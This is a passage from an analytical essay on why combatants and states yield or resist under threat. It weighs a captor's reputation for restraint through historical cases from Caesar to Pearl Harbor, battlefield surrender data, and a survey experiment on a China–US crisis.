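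The Duke of Wellington came to think that he had lost men by ignoring the custom. In January 1812 his army stormed Ciudad Rodrigo, a French-held fortress in Spain, and spared most of the garrison. In April it stormed Badajoz and lost several thousand soldiers. Wellington argued in an 1820 letter that killing the garrison at Ciudad Rodrigo would probably have saved 5,000 men at Badajoz. This is the kind of loss from leniency that the decision formula predicts. But Wellington also mentioned in the letter that Napoleon had ordered his governors to withstand at least one assault before surrendering. The governor of Badajoz therefore had reason to fear Napoleon, and might have refused to surrender even after a massacre at Ciudad Rodrigo.

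### Caesar at Corfinium and in Thessaly

In January 49 BC Julius Caesar marched into Italy to fight Pompey and most of the Senate's leaders. Romans remembered Sulla, who had won an earlier civil war and posted lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, and many expected the same from the next victor. In February Caesar surrounded Corfinium, a town east of Rome where Lucius Domitius Ahenobarbus commanded Pompey's supporters. After Pompey refused to send help, Domitius secretly planned to escape, but his soldiers seized him and offered to hand him over to Caesar.

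Caesar writes in *The Civil War* that he kept the gates shut overnight so that his troops would not plunder the town in the dark. In the morning he called out the senators and knights, briefly reproached them for their ingratitude and let them all go. He gave Domitius back money that he knew Pompey had supplied for soldiers' pay. He kept Domitius's soldiers, who swore an oath to him. Caesar showed restraint toward the soldiers after they had complied, and leniency toward Domitius, who had resisted and never chose to yield.

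The best evidence of the effect comes from letters the senator Cicero wrote to his friend Atticus from the coast south of Rome. On 1 March he reported that farmers and people from the country towns, who talked to him a great deal, cared only about their lands, homesteads and small savings. They now adored Caesar, whom they had dreaded, and feared Pompey, whom they used to trust. Three days later he wrote that the towns were treating Caesar as a god, and sincerely. Cicero is a good witness because he favoured Pompey and hated what he was reporting.

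Caesar meant the releases to have this effect. In a letter of early March, preserved in *Cicero's Letters to Atticus, Book 9*, he called mercy and generosity "our new method of conquering". He wrote that earlier victors had roused hatred by their cruelty and could not keep what they had won, except for Sulla, whom he did not intend to imitate. Caesar sent the letter to two of his agents in Rome, and one of them, Balbus, promptly sent Cicero a copy.

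Towns also had reasons other than mercy to welcome Caesar, and several did so before he released his prisoners at Corfinium. As Caesar tells it, the people of Iguvium gladly received his troops, and the council of Auximum told Pompey's commander that they would not shut out a general with such achievements. The towns of Picenum supplied his army, and Sulmo opened its gates during the siege of Corfinium. Fear of Pompey's side also counted. Cicero conceded that fright might explain the honours paid to Caesar, but thought that people were more afraid of Pompey. Later in March he wrote that travellers from Pompey's camp had heard threats against the towns and constant talk of new Sullas. Caesar also looked likely to win, and Cicero could not see how anyone would beat him. The releases at Corfinium probably affected how the towns felt about yielding more than whether they yielded.

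People with more to lose were slower to trust Caesar. Cicero feared that the kindness was only a preparation for cruelty. Atticus wrote that he would have to rethink his position if Caesar kept acting with good faith and moderation. A correspondent who had just met Caesar later warned Cicero not to assume that the releases would continue after a victory. All three worried about what Caesar would do once he no longer needed anyone to surrender.

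Clemency also had a direct drawback for Caesar, since Domitius and Lentulus Spinther, another senator he had freed at Corfinium, both went back to the war. The following year they were in Pompey's camp, quarrelling over which of them would get Caesar's priesthood after the victory they expected, and Domitius wanted the senators who had stayed in Rome to face trial. When told that men he had released were fighting him again, Caesar replied to Cicero that he was not troubled, because he wanted to be true to himself and them to be true to themselves.

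A better test came in Thessaly, in northern Greece, in 48 BC. Pompey had beaten Caesar at Dyrrachium, and exaggerated reports had spread that Caesar had lost nearly his whole army. The people of Gomphi, who had offered him help a few months earlier, shut their gates. Caesar stormed the town in an afternoon and let his troops plunder it, partly, he says, to frighten other towns. He then reached Metropolis before the news did. The people there had heard the same reports about his army and manned their walls, but when Caesar showed them some prisoners from Gomphi, they opened the gates and he protected them. According to Caesar, every state in Thessaly except Larissa, which a Pompeian army held, compared what had happened to the two towns and let him in.

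Here the counterparty, Metropolis, changed its mind after learning what had happened to neighbouring Gomphi, and other towns could then compare Caesar's harsh treatment of Gomphi with his mild treatment of Metropolis. Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, written more than two centuries later, gives the same sequence, adds that Caesar killed many people at Gomphi, and says only that his treatment of Metropolis won over "some other places". The case is hard to interpret because the prisoners from Gomphi showed both how Caesar treated towns that resisted and that his army could still take a walled town in a day, and either fact could have persuaded Metropolis to surrender.

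### Cromwell in Ireland

Oliver Cromwell landed in Ireland in August 1649 with an English parliamentary army to fight an alliance of Irish Catholics and royalists. On 10 September he called on Drogheda, a walled port north of Dublin, to surrender, and warned its governor that if he refused he would have no cause to blame Cromwell. The governor refused. Cromwell's troops stormed the town the next day and killed most of the garrison of about 3,000, along with priests and an unknown number of townspeople. Cromwell told Parliament that the killing would prevent future bloodshed. He also wrote at once to the commander of Dundalk, the next garrison to the north, saying that he had offered Drogheda mercy and that Dundalk could avoid the same fate by surrendering.

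At first events seemed to prove Cromwell right. The garrisons of Dundalk and Trim fled, and other places in the north soon gave in. But in October his army reached Wexford, and an officer handed over the castle while the town was still discussing terms. Cromwell's soldiers poured into the town and killed around 2,000 people. Drogheda had raised r, but Wexford raised m as well, because it suggested that a town might be massacred while trying to surrender. Royalist accounts of Drogheda had a similar effect, since they alleged that some defenders were killed after laying down their arms on a promise of quarter.

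The towns that heard about both massacres responded differently. New Ross surrendered about a week after Wexford, and Cromwell let the garrison leave. Duncannon and Waterford held out, and he gave up both sieges before the end of the year. Kilkenny surrendered on terms in March 1650. At Clonmel in May, the defenders trapped the attackers inside the breach, killed well over a thousand of them and slipped away at night. The mayor then obtained terms for the townspeople, which Cromwell kept even when he found that the garrison had gone.

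Fear of another Drogheda can explain why Dundalk and perhaps New Ross yielded, but it cannot by itself explain why Waterford held out. The strength of each place probably mattered more. Waterford had good defences and received reinforcements, while winter and disease were wearing down the besiegers. The royalist command was short of money, so weaker garrisons had little hope of relief. Cork and several other southern ports changed sides in the autumn because their English Protestant soldiers preferred Parliament to an alliance with Catholics. These soldiers had less to fear from Cromwell than Irish Catholics did, and less to give up by joining him. Counterparties facing the same record of massacre therefore had different values of m.

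### Pirates and the black flag

Pirates in the early eighteenth century had to create a similar expectation without the backing of a state or custom. The economist Peter Leeson (2010), in *Pirational Choice*, argues that they did it for profit. A sea fight could kill pirates, damage their ship and sink the cargo they wanted. The black flag signaled to a merchant crew that they would live if they surrendered at once and could expect no mercy if they fought. Other raiders had reason not to copy the flag, because flying it could get them hanged, a penalty pirates already faced. Captives whom the pirates released spread word of this policy through ports and newspapers.

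Merchant crews usually surrendered without a fight, and their weakness alone would explain much of this. Leeson puts the average pirate crew at about 80, against perhaps 15 men on an ordinary merchant ship. The sailors also worked for wages and did not own the cargo, so their stake V was small. If a sailor loses 1 when the cargo is taken and 30 when the pirates harm him, yielding is better for him as soon as r exceeds m by about 0.03. With so little at stake, even an unreliable promise of quarter is enough, while a garrison defending its own homes needs a much more reliable one.

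Crews could still be in danger after surrendering the ship, because they sometimes hid money or threw it overboard. Leeson explains much pirate torture as a way of making captives reveal their valuables and of discouraging the next crew from hiding theirs. On this account, compliance meant handing over everything. But a captive with nothing hidden cannot prove it, so torture for information raises m for the honest as well. Leeson argues that this gave pirates a commercial reason to spare captives who cooperated. It is harder to establish how consistently they did so, because much of the record consists of trial evidence, newspaper reports and a popular book of 1724, and the people who produced these had reasons to prefer the lurid cases.

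### The Commissar Order

In June 1941, shortly before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the German high command ordered its troops to shoot captured political commissars, the Communist Party officers attached to Red Army units. A commissar who knew of the order could gain nothing by surrendering, and he had authority over soldiers who might otherwise have given up. German field commanders reported that the order was making Soviet troops fight harder. In September the army asked Hitler's headquarters to reconsider, but Hitler refused. In May 1942 he suspended the order as an experiment, explicitly to encourage encircled Soviet troops to surrender.

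Here an army that felt no sympathy for its prisoners concluded that killing one group of them was causing more German deaths. The requests were made during the fighting, so they were not postwar excuses, but they do not show how large the effect was. More than three million Soviet soldiers surrendered in 1941 while the order was in force. German armoured columns had surrounded most of them, and in the first weeks few could have known how the Germans treated prisoners.

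By the following spring about two million of those prisoners had died, mostly from starvation, disease and shooting. Ordinary soldiers who learned of this had their own reason to fight on, however the Germans treated commissars. They also had reason to fear their own side. *Until the Bitter End* (Lehmann and Zhukov, 2017) recounts that Stalin's Order No. 270 treated soldiers who surrendered as malicious deserters whose families were liable to arrest. The suspension isn't a clean test either, because although the Germans took about 240,000 prisoners near Kharkov later in May 1942, they had encircled those troops too.

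### The captor's dilemma

In *Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing in the Age of Total War* (2004), the historian Niall Ferguson asks why German and Japanese troops fought on long after they had any hope of winning the Second World War, whereas the German army of 1918 had given up fairly quickly. Part of his answer is that soldiers in the later war had more reason to think the enemy would kill them if they tried to surrender. He argues that resistance ended only when the Allies began using propaganda to encourage surrender.

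Dollery and Parsons (2007), in *Niall Ferguson's Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing*, set out the six things that a soldier weighs in his account:

- the chance of death or serious injury if he fights on
- the chance that his own side will execute him for trying to surrender
- the chance that the enemy will kill him as he surrenders
- the quality of life in a prison camp compared with the front
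- the psychological hold of military discipline
- an aversion to surrender that comes from training and the culture of the army

Only the third item and part of the fourth depend on the captor's reputation. Dollery and Parsons reduce the captor's part to the chance of surviving the surrender multiplied by the chance of surviving captivity. Suppose a soldier has an 80% chance of surviving the surrender. If nearly all prisoners survive captivity, his overall chance is close to 80%. But about 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers whom Germany captured died. At that 42% survival rate, his overall chance falls to about 34%. A soldier who cares only about survival would then keep fighting if he had more than about a one in three chance of surviving the fighting.

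The captor also has to decide whether to accept a surrender, which Ferguson calls the captor's dilemma. Prisoners provide information and labour, can serve as hostages, and show their comrades that surrender is safe. But a surrendering soldier may be bluffing, and somebody has to escort him to the rear, often under fire. The individual captor bears most of these risks, while the benefits go to his whole army.

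Some invented figures show how far a captor's interest can differ from his army's. Suppose that accepting a surrender adds one in a thousand to the captor's chance of dying, and that for every 20 surrendering men his army kills, it loses one more soldier to the stiffer resistance that follows. Each killing then leads to an average of 0.05 deaths in the army, which is 50 times the risk the captor avoided. But if those deaths fall at random on an army of 10,000, the killing adds only one in 200,000 to his own risk, far less than taking the prisoner would. A captor who considers only his own safety will therefore shoot, even though this leaves his army worse off.

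The historian Tim Cook's *The Politics of Surrender* (2006) draws on the letters and memoirs of Canadian soldiers in the First World War. It reports that Canadians regularly killed Germans who were trying to surrender, and that some officers told their men before an attack that they wanted no prisoners. The official report on one trench raid in February 1917 stated that the raiders had killed Germans whom smoke had driven out of their dugouts, because leading them back over a high parapet was too difficult. Yet commanders valued prisoners as sources of information and proof of success, and the Canadian Corps captured at least 42,000 Germans. An army's reputation therefore depends on thousands of decisions its commanders do not make. Ferguson mentions an American intelligence report from the Pacific suggesting it would take ice cream and three days' leave to persuade soldiers to bring Japanese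 prisoners in alive.

The timing of a surrender mattered much as it had in sieges. A Canadian lieutenant described German machine-gunners who killed half his company and raised their hands only when his men reached them. The Canadians killed them all. The Hague Conventions had made killing prisoners illegal, but soldiers seem to have applied their own version of the rule that a defender who forces an assault loses his claim to quarter. German gunners who knew this would have had good reason to surrender early, but no reason to stop firing once they had missed the chance.

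The economists Dollery and Parsons object that the captor's dilemma is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the two men face different choices. One chooses whether to fight or give up, and the other whether to kill or capture. The two sides may also swap roles in a later battle, and what happens in one battle changes what each has to gain in the next. Dollery and Parsons still accept Ferguson's main conclusion about incentives. If soldiers on both sides look after themselves, each army may kill more prisoners than is good for it, and both may suffer a longer war. They compare this to overfishing, where each fisherman gains from his own catch but all of them share the damage.

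Dollery and Parsons' objection to the history is more serious. They list mass surrenders well before the end of the war by Italians in Abyssinia, hundreds of thousands of Axis troops after El Alamein and especially in Tunisia, the French army in 1940, and Allied forces in Crete, at Tobruk, in Singapore and in the Philippines. Many Germans also surrendered in France in 1944, despite propaganda and severe punishments from their own side. In the Pacific, American efforts to persuade Japanese soldiers to surrender had little success until the Emperor announced Japan's defeat. Dollery and Parsons conclude that Ferguson's thesis applies in full only to the Eastern Front.

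These cases do not all count against him in the same way. Tunisia and France show that German soldiers were not generally unwilling to surrender. But they were surrendering to the western Allies, whom they had much less reason to fear than the Red Army, so the contrast with the Eastern Front is what one would expect if the captor's reputation mattered. Singapore is weak evidence about individual soldiers' fears, because their commander surrendered the whole force. In *Leaving the Fight*, the military historian John Lynn holds more generally that most prisoners of war never chose to surrender, though he has no precise figures. He argues that their commanders or governments gave them up, most commonly in the case of siege garrisons.

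The Pacific war is the main difficulty for Ferguson's argument. If fear of American captors had been the main obstacle to surrender, an announcement from the Emperor should not have removed it, because the announcement changed what the soldiers' own side required of them but left the Americans' record the same. Ferguson could reply that promises in leaflets counted for little against years of killing, but that would also mean that propaganda did not end Japanese resistance.

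Dollery and Parsons offer another explanation for the difference between the two world wars. In the trenches of the First World War, the same battalions often faced each other for long periods and could repay restraint with restraint. They sometimes arranged unofficial truces, which units that took over a stretch of trench could inherit. American forces in the Pacific moved from island to island, so the opposing troops seldom met twice and had no time to build such habits. This explanation fits the theory of repeated games, but Dollery and Parsons do not test it, and Cook's evidence shows that long acquaintance in the trenches did not stop soldiers from killing prisoners.

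### What the battle data measure

Single cases cannot show how much a captor's reputation matters, because too many other things change at once, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many wars. The three main studies each measure something different, and reputation is only part of what each one measures.

Lehmann and Zhukov studied 597 battles from 82 wars between states, fought from 1939 to 2011. They recorded each pair of opponents in a battle once for each side, which gave 1,720 observations. They tested whether more soldiers surrendered in a battle when more had surrendered earlier in the same war. They theorize that news of earlier surrenders makes a soldier more likely to give up, because if he fights while all his comrades surrender, he runs all the risk with no hope of success.

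They counted earlier surrenders by the same army and, separately, earlier surrenders by other armies to the same opponent. They also tried giving more weight to either recent or nearby battles. The table shows how many standard deviations the logged number of soldiers surrendering changes when earlier surrenders rise by one standard deviation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Earlier surrenders counted | More weight to recent battles | More weight to nearby battles |
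|---|---|---|
| By the same army | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.32) | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.30) |
| By other armies, to the same opponent | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.26) |

Lehmann and Zhukov simulated an average summer battle for the Soviet army in the Second World War. Their model predicts about 69,000 prisoners if there were no earlier surrenders, and about 297,000 if 300,000 soldiers had already been taken prisoner, roughly the Soviet loss at Smolensk in 1941.

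Soldiers might instead surrender because their army is losing. Lehmann and Zhukov tested this by replacing earlier surrenders as the predictor with earlier casualties, and then with the ratio of enemy losses to friendly losses. Neither predicted surrender, so heavy losses alone are less likely to explain the pattern. However, an army can be in a hopeless position, surrounded and out of supplies, before it suffers heavy casualties.

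The second row of the table comes closer to measuring the captor's reputation, since it concerns what other armies did when they faced the same enemy. But it shows only how many surrendered, not how the enemy treated them. The model adjusts for lasting differences between the armies that surrendered, but not for all such differences between the armies that captured them, so an enemy that was unusually good at encircling troops would produce the same pattern as one known for mercy.

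Lehmann and Zhukov used the opponent's ratification of the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of prisoners as a stand-in for the captor's conduct. Ratification alone made no significant difference to how many soldiers surrendered, but it did matter in combination with earlier surrenders. Against opponents that had ratified, a one-standard-deviation rise in earlier surrenders by the same army went with a rise of 0.22 to 0.31 in the current battle. Earlier surrenders had no discernible effect against opponents that had not ratified, which made up about 30% of cases. Lehmann and Zhukov call this evidence tentative, and suggest that soldiers follow their comrades' example only when they think they would survive captivity.

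However, a state's reputation depends on how it treats prisoners, and ratification shows only what it promised. For the years before 1950, the data rely on the 1929 convention, which Germany ratified in 1934. They count Germany in 1941 as having promised to treat prisoners well, though it let most of the Soviet soldiers it captured die. The very large Soviet surrenders of that year may therefore make good treatment seem to encourage surrender more than it does, because the soldiers either did not know how the Germans would treat them or had no way out.

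Geoffrey Wallace measured conduct directly in *Life and Death in Captivity* (2015) and an earlier article, coding how states treated enemy prisoners in the wars between states from 1898 to 2003. Democracies tended to abuse prisoners less, which he attributes more to leaders' accountability to the public than to humane values. Abuse was worse in long wars and in wars over territory. His data come closest to a record on which others could base their expectations, but because he explains the abuse itself, we cannot learn from his results whether better treatment brought more surrenders. The data do show how quickly a record can go out of date, since Japan treated its Russian prisoners well in 1904–05 but Allied prisoners brutally in the Second World War.

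Ryan Grauer's *Why Do Soldiers Give Up?* (2014) is the only one of the three that centres on how soldiers expect the enemy to treat them. Under his self-preservation theory, soldiers choose whichever looks safer, fighting on or becoming prisoners. This is the decision formula applied to a single soldier, with the loss of his own life as the harm. Testing the theory requires evidence of what soldiers believed about the enemy, which researchers usually have to infer from outward signs such as treaties and types of government. Lehmann and Zhukov found that one of those signs, a more democratic opponent, explained almost nothing about surrender once they accounted for earlier surrenders and the size of the battle. But they compared battles within the same wars, so they could easily have missed the effect of a reputation that stayed the same throughout a war.

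### Missing prisoners, reverse causes and punishment for surrender

Prisoner counts leave out soldiers who were killed while trying to surrender, and these deaths matter most for judging a merciless captor. If an army shoots half of the soldiers who try to surrender, the records show only half of the attempts. Cook notes that one Canadian division took over 1,000 prisoners on the Somme, and that nobody knows how many more Germans died while surrendering. A low count of prisoners taken by a brutal army can therefore mean that soldiers were afraid to surrender, or that they were killed when they tried.

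Stories have a similar bias. Only the crews that a pirate released could describe how he had treated them, so his mercy was more likely to be reported than his treachery. Massacres such as Drogheda became famous partly because both sides used them, Cromwell as a warning and his enemies as an accusation. A town that opened its gates and came to no harm gave chroniclers little to write about, so cases where restraint worked uneventfully are probably missing from the record.

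Causation can also run the other way, from resistance to cruelty. An army that meets little resistance loses fewer men and has less to avenge, so it can more easily be merciful. The Canadians who refused quarter at Ypres in 1915 had just lost more than two-thirds of their 1,500 attackers. Wallace's finding that long wars bring worse abuse could reflect the same effect. If hard fighting makes captors cruel, cruelty and stubborn resistance will go together across many wars even if no soldier ever fought on because he feared capture. The cases of Caesar's prisoners at Metropolis and the German commanders' requests in 1941 are valuable here because they include some evidence of what people thought at the time and which event came first.

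A captor controls only part of what a soldier loses by surrendering. If his own side will punish him or his family for giving up, that penalty, P, is added to the stake, V, so he yields only when (r − m)H exceeds V + P. Against the conditional agent in the earlier example, yielding averts harm worth 25.5 and the stake is 10, so any penalty above 15.5 makes him fight on, however well the enemy treats its prisoners. Napoleon's order to his governors and Stalin's Order No. 270 both worked this way. Lehmann and Zhukov found that when senior officers had recently surrendered, more of the rank and file did so in later battles, with effects of 0.13 to 0.25 standard deviations within the same army. They read this as a sign that threats of punishment deter less once the officers who make them have surrendered. Officers can also tell their men that the enemy kills all its prisoners, which takes no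 resources and is hard for a soldier to check without surrendering.

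## Reputation for restraint in disputes between states

Researchers can't use battle records to separate the effect of a captor's reputation from everything else that makes soldiers surrender, but in an experiment they can change only the reputation. Cebul and colleagues ran such an experiment about a dispute between states, surveying a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans online in March 2018.

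### An imaginary crisis over the Senkaku Islands

Respondents acted as policy advisers in a crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu islands (Senkaku in Japanese), which Japan administers, in the East China Sea. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. American security experts explain that China would provoke US forces nearby to pressure them into leaving.

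The survey varied two other facts at random. Some respondents read that the experts said China had military superiority in the region, and the rest read that the experts said the United States did. Every respondent read that in 2020 China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam by dividing the Paracel Islands. Some then read that China had kept the deal ever since, and the rest read that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

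Respondents rated how likely China was to contest the US military presence if the United States refused the demand (r in the decision formula) and if it conceded (m). They then recommended a response on a four-step scale, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. In both middle options, the United States would refuse at first. It would then ask Japan to concede if any conflict arose in one option, and only if more than 100 Americans died in the other.

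The table shows how much each fact changed the average answer, in points on the scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Fact about China | Belief in its threat | Belief in its assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It kept the deal with Vietnam | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.12) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49) | −0.29 (−0.43 to −0.15) |
| It has military superiority | 0.40 (0.27 to 0.52) | −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03) | −0.18 (−0.32 to −0.04) |

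Keeping the deal made China's assurance more believable and left its threat about as believable as before. Keeping it also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. If people took restraint towards those who yield as a sign of general softness, belief in the threat should have fallen. It may have fallen slightly, as the estimated change was −0.07 after controlling for respondents' politics, education and other characteristics.

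Military superiority made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so. It helped China overall because the first effect was about twice as large. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so the threat had room to become more believable. A state whose threats everyone already believes might gain little from more power and lose more through distrust. They argue that strong states most need a reputation for restraint, but in the survey, having kept the deal helped a strong China no more than a weak one.

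The average ratings also show that much distrust remained. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents who read that China had reopened the deal put the likelihood of further pressure at about 2.3 if the United States conceded and 2.0 if it refused. Those who read that China had kept the deal put it at about 1.9 if the United States conceded and 2.0 if it refused. These ratings aren't probabilities, but they suggest that respondents saw almost no gap between r and m even when China had behaved well. Keeping one agreement made conceding look no more dangerous than refusing, which is still a weak reason to concede.

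### From the record to the decision

Cebul and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the kept deal's effect on resistance came from changes in particular beliefs. The method combines an estimate of how far the kept deal shifted a belief with an estimate of how far resistance varied with that belief among people who had read the same facts. The analysis indicated that the kept deal reduced resistance partly by making China's assurance more believable. Military superiority increased resistance by making the assurance less believable, but reduced it more by making the threat more believable.

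This evidence is weaker than the evidence in the table, because the researchers assigned the facts at random but could not assign the beliefs. The analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both a respondent's beliefs and the choice to resist. A general dislike of China could easily influence both, by making a person doubt China's promises and want to stand firm. The analysis also assumes that a belief has the same effect on resistance whichever facts the respondent read. Cebul and colleagues think this second assumption is reasonable, but accept that they can't rule out unmeasured influences.

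The survey also sampled citizens, whereas governments make these decisions, and leaders tend to be more patient and better at anticipating an opponent's next move. Cebul and colleagues argue that this makes the public a harder test, since ordinary people are more likely to focus on the immediate threat and ignore what might follow. They found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. The scenario may also have made the record more influential than it would be in practice. The experts stated it as an agreed fact, whereas real governments argue about who broke a deal and whether an old case applies to a new one. The islands were also under Japanese administration, so Americans had less to lose by conceding them than by giving up their own territory.

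Both versions of the story concerned Vietnam after it had made a deal. Respondents learned nothing about how China treated states that refused its demands, so the experiment tested restraint after compliance, not leniency toward states that refused. It also lacked a control group that read nothing about China's past, so the difference of 0.34 could come from trust that the kept deal created, trust that the reopened deal destroyed, or both.

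### Why weak states refuse strong ones

If fear of further demands makes states resist, strong states should often fail to get what they demand. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collected 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened force. The target complied fully in 87 of them (41%).

| Type of case | Threats | Share that succeeded |
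|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| All other cases | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger mobilised troops or made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Challenger did neither | 48 | 13% |

The last two rows are a reminder that threats still have to be believable. The other rows suggest that power alone doesn't bring compliance, but those are simple comparisons, and challengers choose when to make threats. A weak state probably threatens a stronger one only when it has unusual reason to expect success, which would raise its success rate regardless of its reputation for restraint.

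Sechser's own explanation is that targets resist to protect their reputations. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), he argues that a challenger could make up for the damage to the target's reputation by asking for less or offering something in return, but that strong challengers tend to underestimate the damage and offer too little. In the decision formula, the target adds the value of its reputation, R, to its stake, V, and yields only if (r − m)H exceeds V + R. His later study of more than 200 threats, *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018), found that challengers with limited ability to make further challenges succeeded more often.

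Cebul and colleagues think there is a simpler explanation, which is that the target expects later demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has for now. In Sechser's account, the target resists because doing so may deter those demands. Sechser's result fits both accounts, because a target can yield more safely to a challenger that can't easily make further demands, and also has less reason to protect its reputation. The accounts differ on how much a reputation for restraint can help. If the target fears only this challenger, a good enough record could remove the problem. If it also fears what other states will conclude from its surrender, the challenger's record can't remove that fear.

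The Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 show how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. Stalin wanted a naval base at Hanko, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border further from Leningrad, to protect the city from a German attack. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviets, and Finland ceded more than Stalin had first demanded. The Finns had good reason to fear further demands. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following year. But Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses the same crisis to argue that power tempts a state to demand more and so to run a greater risk of refusal. Strong states may therefore fail because V is large, even when their assurances are as good as other states'.

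Other scholars blame poor judgement of the enemy's resolve, or weapons that let a state fight with so little sacrifice that its threats no longer prove determination. Sechser reviews these explanations in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, and shows that results can depend heavily on how a few cases are classified. The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain had reported, from only 19 cases, that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. When Sechser reclassified three doubtful successes as failures, the Cold War figure fell to 27%.

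### When harshness spoils the promise

A challenger can try to make its threat more believable by doing some of the harm in advance. The political scientist Max Abrahms argues that extreme violence also makes people doubt that the violence would stop, and calls this the credibility paradox. He tested it on a national sample of American adults, in an experiment that Joseph Young describes in *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?*

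All participants read about a group that had captured American hostages, demanded the release of some imprisoned associates and promised to lay down its weapons in return. In one version the group left its hostages unharmed, and in the other it killed them. Those who read about the killings were 23% more likely to believe that the group would not disarm if it got what it wanted. They were also 20% more likely to give its aims the most extreme rating, although the demand was the same. Abrahms concludes that people infer extreme goals from extreme methods. In the formula, killing the hostages raises m.

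Young objects that the experiment may reflect American attitudes to terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, and that many groups that use terrorism do have extreme aims. If so, people who infer goals from methods may be reasoning sensibly. The abstract of Abrahms's paper, which Schneier (2013) reprints in *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic*, cites other research in which terrorist attacks made governments less likely to comply, especially as civilian deaths rose. But governments have other reasons to refuse, since rewarding killers may encourage imitators or anger voters even if everyone expects the group to keep its promise.

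The political scientist Reid Pauly argues that the difficulty extends to coercion in general. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), he calls it the assurance dilemma: what a state does to strengthen a threat tends to weaken its promise not to carry the threat out. He develops the idea in his book *The Art of Coercion*. Its introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, gives three reasons why a state may go on punishing a target that has complied:

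- It has tied several demands to one punishment, so meeting one demand brings no relief.
- Other governments, or politicians at home, want more and can inflict the punishment themselves.
- The target's concession reveals something that leads to new demands, as when a state admits to a weapons programme nobody knew about.

None of these problems requires bad faith. A state can intend to show restraint and still be unable to do so, so a good record may not reassure a target that sees one of them. Pauly's remedies are to attach a separate punishment to each demand, to control or buy off potential spoilers, and to tell the target in advance what the challenger already knows.

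Pauly's main cases are attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein partly cooperated during the early 1990s, then concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If he was right, r and m were equal and he gained nothing by letting the inspectors in.

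In these cases, a bad record also did not always prevent agreement. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 after long efforts by the United States and Britain to reassure its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, and eight years later American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him. Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Pauly attributes this to the other assurances Iran obtained, including that the nuclear sanctions would be kept separate from disputes over missiles and foreign policy. States sometimes make partial concessions without any assurance. Iran scaled back its weapons work after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when nobody was trying to reassure it, though it continued some of the work in secret.

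Criminals have the same problem as states. In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid. Some victims doubted that paying would recover their files, and the hackers did little to restore them. Victims with backups had no need to pay, so distrust explains only part of why so few paid.

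### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Pauly's conclusion also draws on a case in which a challenger kept adding demands. In 1941, the United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, and President Franklin Roosevelt tried to use that dependence to restrain Japan's expansion in Asia. He deliberately kept Japan uncertain about his policy, and spoke of putting a noose around its neck and wanting to "give it a jerk now and then". The United States began oil sanctions that summer.

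On 28 August, Japan's ambassador, Kichisaburō Nomura, offered significant concessions, including a commitment to non-aggression towards Japan's neighbours, worded much as the Americans had proposed in April. On 3 September, Roosevelt replied with two further conditions. Nomura consulted Tokyo and offered more the next day, in the wording the Americans had asked for. The United States rejected this offer too and ended the talks.

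When Japan's leaders met in the presence of the Emperor on 6 September, the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, said that a permanent embargo would gradually weaken the country's defences. The leaders decided to keep negotiating while preparing for war. In mid-November, an American report judged that Japan could not bear the strain much longer and would have to give in or fight. Roosevelt reopened the talks on 17 November and, according to Pauly, Nomura was ready to comply. On 26 November, the United States presented ten more demands. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

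Pauly concludes that Japan's leaders came to believe the embargo would continue whatever they did. Each offer had brought another demand, much as Vietnam's deal did in the less favourable version of the survey. The leaders weighed a war they would probably lose against a decline they thought certain. Doubts about American power don't explain their decision, because they knew how strong the United States was.

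This reading has weaknesses. Japan had offered concessions but had not yet carried any out, so the United States was raising its demands during a negotiation, not punishing a state that had complied. Its demands may also have been too high from the start, since Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where it had been fighting since 1937, and Japan's army was unwilling to leave. The fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor had already sailed when the ten demands reached Tokyo, although its commander had orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain why Japan went to war. The case shows most clearly how, within a few months, a challenger can acquire a reputation for raising its demands in the eyes of the state it most needs to persuade.

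### Do leaders look at past behaviour at all?

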